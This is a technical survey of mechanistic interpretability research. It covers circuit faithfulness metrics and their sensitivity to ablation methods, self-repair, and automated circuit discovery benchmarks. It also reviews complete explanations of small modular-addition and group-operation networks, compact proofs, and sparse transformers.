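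Next, they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found four. When they patched all four, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John". They named the four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. Working further back, they arrived at 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Label the word after the first "John" as preceded by "John" |
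| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", match that label and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring the signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
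| Backup name movers | 8 | Raise the score of "Mary" if researchers disable the name movers |

The induction heads work much as they do in the ABABA example, but here their output serves as a pointer rather than predicting the next word.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the name to avoid, the position to avoid, or both. The logit difference was 3.55 before they patched these heads with outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentence had other names in the same positions, the difference fell to 2.45. When it had the same subject but the first "John" and "Mary" had swapped places, the difference fell to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. With both signals reversed, it reached −3.16. The heads therefore send both kinds of information, and position has the larger effect. This result is more informative than a list of important heads because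 it predicts how the answer changes when the signal changes.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for the finished circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and C∖K the circuit without the heads in K. For each of these, F is the average logit difference that remains after mean ablation of all heads outside it. Mean ablation replaces each head's output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template.

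Faithfulness requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. But Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP block running. When they disabled all the MLP blocks after the first, the logit difference dropped to −1.1. The 87% therefore depends on the MLP blocks as well as the circuit's heads, and they left the role of those blocks for later work.

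Faithfulness alone can't reveal a missing backup. Suppose that a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. A researcher who finds one gets a perfect score and never learns about the other. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in C

In the two-circuit example, if K is the circuit that the researcher found, nothing remains of C, but the model still does the task.

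Twenty-six heads have about 67 million possible subsets, too many to try. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the gaps were small. Then they built K one head at a time, picking the head with the largest effect at each step, and found gaps of up to 3.09. The largest gap is also 87% of the model's original score, but here a higher percentage is worse. The sets mixed heads from different groups, so we can't tell from these gaps what the circuit is missing.

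Minimality requires every head v in the circuit to contribute something:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large for some set K of other heads in C

The formula allows other heads to be absent because v may be a backup that matters only when they are. Every head passed, but the test was lenient, since the weakest heads changed the score by about 1% of the original logit difference.

Judged by faithfulness alone, a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative name movers and several other heads was better than the full circuit. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. But it did worse on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups of them. Both circuits failed about equally badly on the sets they had built to expose incompleteness.

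Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model finds the right name by dropping the repeated one, then repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

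### How the method of testing changes the score

To disable part of a network, a researcher has to replace its activations with other values. Zero ablation uses zeros, which is arbitrary because later parts may depend on an activation's usual average. Mean ablation uses the average over a set of reference sentences, which keeps information the sentences share, such as the fact that a name is coming, and removes what varies between them. Resampling uses activations from another input, which are values the network actually produces but also carry information about that input.

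*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates the last point with a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When the whole model was mean-ablated, its answers were right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With resampling, they were never right, because the inserted activations came from an athlete in a different sport.

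A score therefore depends on what the model does with everything ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, subtract this baseline. If m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every part ablated,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model scores 4 and the circuit scores 3. If the ablated model has no preference, its score is 0 and the circuit recovers 3 ÷ 4 = 75%. If researchers instead resample from sentences with the opposite answer, the ablated model might score −4, and a circuit that still scores 3 recovers 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5%. In practice, changing the ablation method usually changes the circuit's score as well.

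Miller and colleagues found that no two of seven earlier studies had used the same method. They then repeated the faithfulness test on the IOI circuit with small variations. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position in the sentence gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions specified in the circuit. Scores were higher for sentences in which the subject comes first, and rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages. The original study had described its circuit as a set of connections but tested whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the positions in the original hypothesis, the median score was well above 100%.

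A circuit that scores far above 100% is a poor description of the model. The excess can come from leaving out parts of the model that work against the right answer. Without its two negative name movers, the IOI circuit has a logit difference of 4.07, which is higher than the whole model's.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5 = 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, selects the smallest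 circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%, averaging the scores of individual prompt pairs. Its 85% is therefore not comparable with the 87% for the IOI circuit.

A circuit with a good average score can also do badly on individual prompts. For the IOI circuit, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero.

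Testing a circuit's parts can give a very different score from testing its connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits for copying a token from earlier in the text. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of each part in the circuit than when they kept only the connections the search had selected. On the IOI circuit, however, testing connections had raised the score. Because the choice of test can raise or lower the score, a reader can't correct for it by subtracting a few points.

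A circuit's measured faithfulness depends just as much on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 on several kinds of sentence and tested each circuit on the others. Faithfulness was scored so that 1 would match the model. With one common search method and 5% of the model's connections, a circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on sentences of that kind and −0.62 on sentences with three people. The comparison is of limited use, since 0.07 is already poor, but it shows that a circuit's faithfulness can differ between kinds of sentence that count as the same task.

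Miller and colleagues argue that there is no single right circuit until an ablation method is specified. They used a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so the correct steps were known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resampling, which preserves it because positions are the same in every input. For IOI, they would use zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to take that behavior as given. Their argument is convincing, and it implies that a faithfulness score is meaningful only together with the ablation method used.

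### Causal scrubbing

The three tests check which heads belong to the circuit but not the roles that researchers assign to them, so a circuit could pass even if someone had mixed up the roles. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter method that tests the whole hypothesis.

A hypothesis about what a part does implies that some changes to its activation won't affect the network's output. For example, if a part only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation for 4 with its activation for 10 should leave the output the same. In causal scrubbing, researchers make all the replacements the hypothesis allows, both inside and outside the circuit, and check how much of the network's performance remains. Each path from input to output can get its own replacement, so two parts that take in the same activation may receive versions of it from different inputs.

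Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from a sentence that had other names in the same positions, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. If these heads passed on only the position of the first "John", the replacement should have made no difference. That description of them is therefore wrong, even though it would give the same list of heads as a correct one. The same kind of replacement had almost no effect for the induction and duplicate-token heads, which supports the view that their signal is mostly about position.

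Redwood Research used the full method to refine its accounts of a small language model's induction mechanism and of a model that classifies sequences of parentheses. The method is harder to use on large models because, as Miller and colleagues point out, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Passing the test also means little if the hypothesis is vague. A hypothesis that allows no replacements always passes, for the same reason that GPT-2's total was a perfect but uninformative account of how it adds three numbers.

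### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the model's logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now raised the score of "Mary", and the negative name movers lowered it less. Researchers call this self-repair. It makes ablation misleading, because removing a part can have little effect even when that part produces most of the result in the intact model.

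Wang and colleagues suspected that networks learn to compensate for ablated parts because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts off. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that later layers compensated for an ablated attention layer even in models trained without dropout. Part of the compensation comes from LayerNorm, a step that rescales a transformer's residual stream. If ablation makes the stream smaller, LayerNorm enlarges everything that remains, including other contributions to the same answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this can make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but also reports that self-repair is noisy and hard to summarise in one number.

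Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no other part needs to switch on when one is removed. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, which depends heavily on one or two "core" neurons in each model. They adjusted a core neuron's signal by a dose λ instead of deleting it. The neuron has its normal activation at λ = 1, the activation from the opposite statement at λ = −1, and the midpoint between them at λ = 0.

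Zero ablation can set a neuron's activation far from the halfway point. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 5. Setting the neuron to 0 gives λ = −5 for the true statement, which produces an exaggerated signal for "false" when the researcher meant only to remove the signal.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the right answer at each dose. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a line, at least within the normal range of activations:

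contribution = a + γλ

A neuron with a negative γ is a counterweight, and 52 of the 68 neurons were counterweights. One in Gemma lowered the right answer's score by 2.1 in the normal model and raised it by 3.9 once the researchers reversed the core signal strongly enough. They fitted the lines without the results from halfway doses, and most of those results fell close to the lines. The counterweight responds to the core neuron in the same way throughout, and ablation only makes this visible.

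This explains some self-repair well, but probably not all of it. Ahmad and colleagues tested one kind of judgment and chose neurons linked to words about truth and falsity. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the rule, all as counterweights, which leaves three unexplained. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to rescaling. The earlier 30% is a share of a head's direct effect, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other.

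Whatever the cause, researchers can block the compensation while they measure a part. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare the problem to two people throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so the bottle breaks even if Suzy doesn't throw. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock misses, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. In a model, this means holding some of the later heads at their original outputs while patching an earlier one. On the IOI circuit, ordinary patching gave an effect of 0.74 for the backup heads and 0.14 for the name movers. With compensation blocked, the effect was 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

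### Automated discovery and the benchmark

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates this step. ACDC goes through the network's connections from the output backwards, ablates each in turn, and removes those that hardly affect the result. It recovered most of a circuit already found by hand. But it doesn't explain what the remaining parts do, and patching every connection separately is slow.

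Faster methods estimate the effects. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, like the score that Arora and colleagues used for neurons, so it can score all connections after a few runs. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, takes gradients at several points between the two inputs, as Integrated Gradients does. Other methods learn a mask that switches off as many connections as possible while keeping the output similar.

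Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare such methods on IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Each method produces circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and the benchmark plots their faithfulness against size. It then computes two scores:

- CPR is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model.
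- CMD is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and 0 means that circuits of every size match the model.

EAP-IG did best on average. For IOI in GPT-2 small, one version had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On the harder set of science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the same version scored 0.22 and random circuits scored 0.74. Patching every connection exactly did not always beat the estimates. For IOI in the small model Qwen-2.5, exact patching scored 0.49, compared with 0.02 for an estimate. This is perhaps because exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are missing.

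The same version of EAP-IG reached a CPR of 1.85 on IOI in GPT-2 small. This means that its circuits overshoot the model by 0.85 on average, so they can't be the ones that got the CMD of 0.03. CMD is the more useful metric for understanding how the model works, and not just which parts help it most.

High scores don't guarantee that a method has found the right connections either. The benchmark includes a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit. They measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The version of EAP-IG with the best average scores elsewhere got 0.71, below the top score of 0.81 from another version, and exact patching got only 0.28. One small model is weak evidence, but it is the only one in this comparison whose true circuit is known.

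In a later competition on the benchmark, three teams entered eight methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several methods raised CPR, and that dropping connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples led to strong CMD scores. The entry that dropped these connections lowered CMD on IOI in Qwen-2.5 from 0.02 to 0.01, but its CMD on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B was 0.45, worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

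All these methods assume that a better circuit gets a better score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size. They gave each circuit a faithfulness score based on how closely its output probabilities matched the model's. They then measured how often it gave the right kind of answer on new prompts, which for most tasks meant the same answer as the model. Across four automated methods for finding circuits, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

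With resampling, these mistakes were usually small, with an average loss of one or two percentage points of agreement. Zero ablation did much worse on a task about comparing years, using circuits that Geng and colleagues had made by editing a known one. It ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of about 25 points. They attribute the errors to the changes ablation makes around the circuit, which give the remaining parts inputs they would never get in the intact model. To check, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the original signals on connections outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and the corrections held on new prompts.

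This is strong evidence that a circuit's surroundings affect its score, but weaker evidence about which circuit is closer to the model's real mechanism. Geng and colleagues also ablated the rest of the model when they tested the circuits on new prompts, so their better circuit is the one that better reproduces answers under ablation.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues add tests that leave the rest of the model running. "Kill" is the damage from patching the circuit, as a share of the damage from patching all the candidate heads. A circuit can have a high kill score simply because it contains heads that the model needs for everything, so they also subtract the average damage to other tasks:

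net = kill (at most 1) − average damage to other tasks

A circuit with a kill score of 0.9 and 0.5 damage to other tasks has a net score of 0.4. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) evaluates each circuit on six measures, including whether the search finds a similar circuit on a new sample of data. This check matters because several different circuits can pass the same test.

### A checklist for reading a circuit paper

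- Which prompts does the claim cover, and did the researchers test the circuit on prompts that they had not used to find it?
- What did they put in place of the ablated parts, and how does the model score with everything ablated?
- If the paper draws arrows between parts, did the researchers test those connections or only the parts?
- Is the score an average of percentages or a percentage of averages, and how widely does it vary between prompts?
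- How do a random circuit and a simpler one of about the same size score on the same test?
- What happens when the researchers remove the circuit and leave the rest of the model running? If the behaviour survives, did they look for backups?
- Does any experiment test what each part does, for example by swapping in an activation that should make no difference?

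## Explaining a small network completely

The circuit for "Mary" and "John" covers 26 attention heads of GPT-2 small and leaves out the MLP blocks. Researchers who want to explain a whole network have mostly chosen small networks that do a single job. The best-known example adds two numbers modulo 113, meaning it keeps the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, much as a clock shows 1 three hours after 10.

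In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network quickly memorised these, but got the other sums right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues say they fully reverse engineered the algorithm it learned.

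### Adding by rotation

The network places every number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this at several frequencies. At frequency k, consecutive numbers are separated by an angle of w = 2πk/113.

1. The embedding, which converts each input token into a list of numbers, represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way.
2. The attention heads and the neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
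3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).
4. The network adds up these scores over all its frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, its maximum.

The same procedure modulo 7 shows why one frequency isn't enough. Take 3 + 5 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1.

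| Candidate c | Score at w = 2π/7 | Score at w = 4π/7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With the first frequency alone, the right answer leads by 0.38, and a little noise could put a wrong answer ahead. Adding the doubled frequency increases the lead to 1.60, because the second wave is low at the candidates where the first is still high. Modulo 113, any single frequency gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998. When the network's five frequencies are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

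### The evidence for the account

Nanda and colleagues started with the weights. The embedding has substantial components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of those six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The matrix of weights from the neurons to the output scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix by size.

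If the account is right, the neurons' activations along these ten directions should give cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). These two functions explain between 93% and 98% of the variance along these directions. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

Nanda and colleagues then tested the account with ablations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and changed no answers.

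The account is therefore slightly better at addition than the network, and the parts it omits look like noise that slightly hurts performance. Circuits that score above 100% raise the same problem, but here the loss is so close to zero (about 0.0000002) that the difference hardly matters.

Knowing the mechanism also let Nanda and colleagues track how it developed during training, which they could not have seen from the network's answers. They calculated how well the network would do at each stage with only the five frequencies, and how well it would do without them. The rotation mechanism formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on new sums stayed flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed what the network had memorised.

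"Fully reverse engineered" was still an overstatement, because Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons compute the output from the input. They also acknowledged that the analysis took a lot of manual work for one small network and one task.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks with nearly the same design can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The normal kind learned the rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock. In the other kind, they fixed the attention to always give both numbers the same weight. This network couldn't use attention to multiply, as the Clock does, and instead learned an algorithm they named the Pizza.

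The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between a and b. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the direction of the line identifies the answer. Finding it takes only absolute values, which these neurons compute easily. But if a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the direction is hard to make out. The score of a candidate therefore has an extra factor:

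|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

Here is what this does to three sums that all equal 1 modulo 7, at the frequency w = 2π/7:

| Sum | Clock: right answer and nearest rivals | Pizza: right answer and nearest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 and 0.62 | 1.00 and 0.62 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 and 0.62 | 0.62 and 0.39 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 and 0.62 | 0.22 and 0.14 |

Both algorithms get all three sums right, but the Pizza's scores depend on the difference between a and b as well as on their sum. Zhong and colleagues measured how strongly the right answer's score depends on the difference, using a scale from 0 to 1 where lower values mean stronger dependence. Their normal network got 0.85, and the one with fixed attention got 0.17.

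They also reduced the second network to one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%, which would have looked like a good fit without the Pizza formula for comparison. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar overlap, with each algorithm's formulas explaining 81% of the variance in artificial scores generated by the other.

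When Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention, networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Some networks may combine both. Many used neither, or at least did not arrange the numbers in clean circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left most of the others unexplained, even though the task is only addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single description that covers the different solutions.

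### What the neurons compute

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained the neuron layer for networks of the Pizza type. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase φ, an angle that determines which midpoints activate it most. In its effect on the output, the same neuron has a phase of almost exactly 2φ. Yip and colleagues recognised the sum over all these neurons as an approximation of an integral over φ from −π to π:

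∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, as in the rectangle method taught in schools. The midpoint has only half the angle that the answer needs, and doubling the phase corrects this. In the network studied most closely, the neurons' sum differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency.

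This also explained why the network's output scores fitted the Clock formula better (98% of the variance) than the Pizza formula (86%), although its fixed attention ruled out the Clock. Someone who looked only at the outputs would have assigned the network the wrong algorithm. Yip and colleagues traced the better fit to a weaker signal in each neuron at twice its main frequency, which raises the score of the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues had seen doubled frequencies in their network, but thought they had little effect on its final predictions.

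Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides, and the integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks. The explanation therefore fits many of these networks, but not all.

Theorists have since studied whether such a design is guaranteed to work and why training produces it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network with weights of this form and random phases adds correctly with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how a neuron's random starting weights determine which frequency it settles on. But Memana (2026) found in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a neuron trained alone need not settle on a single frequency.

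Multiplication modulo a prime turns into addition when each number is written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a network trained to multiply modulo 113 uses few frequencies, and its neurons fall into clear groups, when the analysis arranges the numbers by their exponents. Earlier analyses did not arrange them this way, so the networks appeared to use every frequency at once and multiplication seemed much messier than addition.

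### Grading an account by the proof it allows

The evidence so far consists of how well formulas fit and what ablations do, and both can mislead. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed to turn an account into a mathematical proof. The proof consists of a computation on the network's weights that gives a number b, and an argument that b can't be higher than the network's true accuracy:

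b ≤ accuracy

The account gets a good grade if the computation is short and b is close to the true accuracy. Running the network on every input gives an exact b without any understanding of the network, but it takes very long. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0 is quick but trivial. An account helps by justifying shortcuts, such as treating many inputs as one case. The proof has to assume the worst about everything the account leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most harmful values possible.

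They tried the idea on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These have one attention head and no MLP block. The head attends more to larger numbers (each step up multiplies the attention by about 3.4) and copies the number it attends to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use more or less of this account. These are some of the averages:

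| What the proof relies on | Operations, roughly | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network splits into separate paths, and the order of the numbers hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also, attention depends on the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |
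| The same as the 70.2% proof, with a cheaper approximation of the attention weights | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. Further shortcuts weaken the bound much more. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that the account described more accurately, which supports using tightness as a measure of faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, recommends compact proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

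Noise in the weights is the main obstacle. In these networks, one pattern, the size of the number, dominates attention and is about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest looks like noise and does little harm when the network runs. But the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each with its own small errors. A proof can save time by approximating each matrix separately, but then it has to allow for all the errors reinforcing each other. The sum of 100 errors of 0.01 with random signs is typically around 0.1, but it could be as large as 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices separately, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, too large for the proof to establish anything useful.

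Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with their integral. Without checking every input, they could only guarantee that the error was at most 48% to 70%, while the real error was 3% to 5%. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, such proofs will fail for networks with many layers, even where people understand the main mechanism perfectly.

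### Two accounts of one network

Compact proofs helped settle a disagreement about networks that learn group multiplication, a generalisation of modular addition. In the most-studied case, each of the two inputs is one of the 120 ways to shuffle five objects, and the network has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, just as the Clock combines two rotations. Stander and colleagues studied the same networks in 2024 and concluded instead that each neuron corresponds to a set of shuffles, such as all those that move the second object to the fourth place. In their account, the neuron is inactive if the combined shuffle belongs to the set. Otherwise, it raises the scores of the shuffles outside the set.

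Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts correctly describe single neurons but don't explain how the neurons work together. In their own account, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced ones in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of these vectors (25 pairs in this case), and the pairs' combined contributions favour the right answer. Both earlier observations follow from this account, which also explains why networks learn one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size. The rarer kind needs at least 100 neurons.

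Wu and colleagues then trained 100 networks and tried to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of each. Using the new account, they proved that 45 of the networks were at least 95% accurate, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. The account based on sets of shuffles gave a bound of 0% for all 100. The new account gave a bound of 0% for roughly half the networks. Wu and colleagues examined these and found that many worked differently from the account, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no neuron.

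Wu and colleagues treat a failed proof as weak evidence against an account, because a proof can also fail when its assumptions are more pessimistic than necessary. They also found that interventions can seem to support a false account. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with a series of interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which that account can't be true, and the results still seemed to support it. A paper about a larger model that offers only successful interventions may have the same weakness.

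### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, no longer insists that an explanation be a proof. It accepts an estimate of how well a network performs, if the estimate is reasoned from the network's weights without running it on examples. Unlike a proof, an estimate doesn't have to assume the worst about noise.

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The ones ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest of these has ten weights and handles sequences of two numbers. ARC calculated from the weights alone that the network should be wrong about once in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs for similar precision.

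ARC has a demanding test for full understanding, which counts in bits the coincidences an explanation relies on. Each fact about the weights that the explanation depends on adds one bit if it had an even chance of being false. For the network with ten weights, the total was about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that had to be almost equal. An explanation is complete if its total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

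ARC more or less understands the next network too, which has 32 weights, but not the one with 432 weights, which handles sequences of ten with 95.3% accuracy. In that network, ARC found clear roles for five of the 16 neurons. One of them tracks the largest number before the most recent one. Based on this, ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to the handmade network, which therefore only partly explains how the trained one does the task.

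ARC proposes an easier target than full understanding, an estimate that is as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. This is difficult because sampling works very well. Testing the 432-weight network on 10,000 random inputs would usually give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. In a talk at the end of August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still called the target surprisingly difficult.

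ARC hopes to automate the search for explanations, perhaps with the same kind of optimisation used to train networks. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director gives the most ambitious version of the plan about a 10% chance of succeeding before AI overtakes human researchers. He is confident that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, but thinks it less likely than not that finding one is about as easy as training the network. The explanations may also not be readable. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

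### Training networks with few connections

Another option is to train a network that is easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Having so few connections makes it hard for the network to spread a concept across many neurons.

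Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well after mean ablation of everything else. When they instead ablated only the circuit, performance collapsed. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predict code equally well.

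The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. It has 12 nodes and nine connections.

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal from there.
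3. The copied signal raises the score of the matching closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether a list in the code should end with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If this is right, the model should make mistakes when a nested list is very long, because the extra text dilutes the average. Gao and colleagues found that it does, and that dense models of similar ability make the same mistake. They also made the model close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's size, because they concern inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

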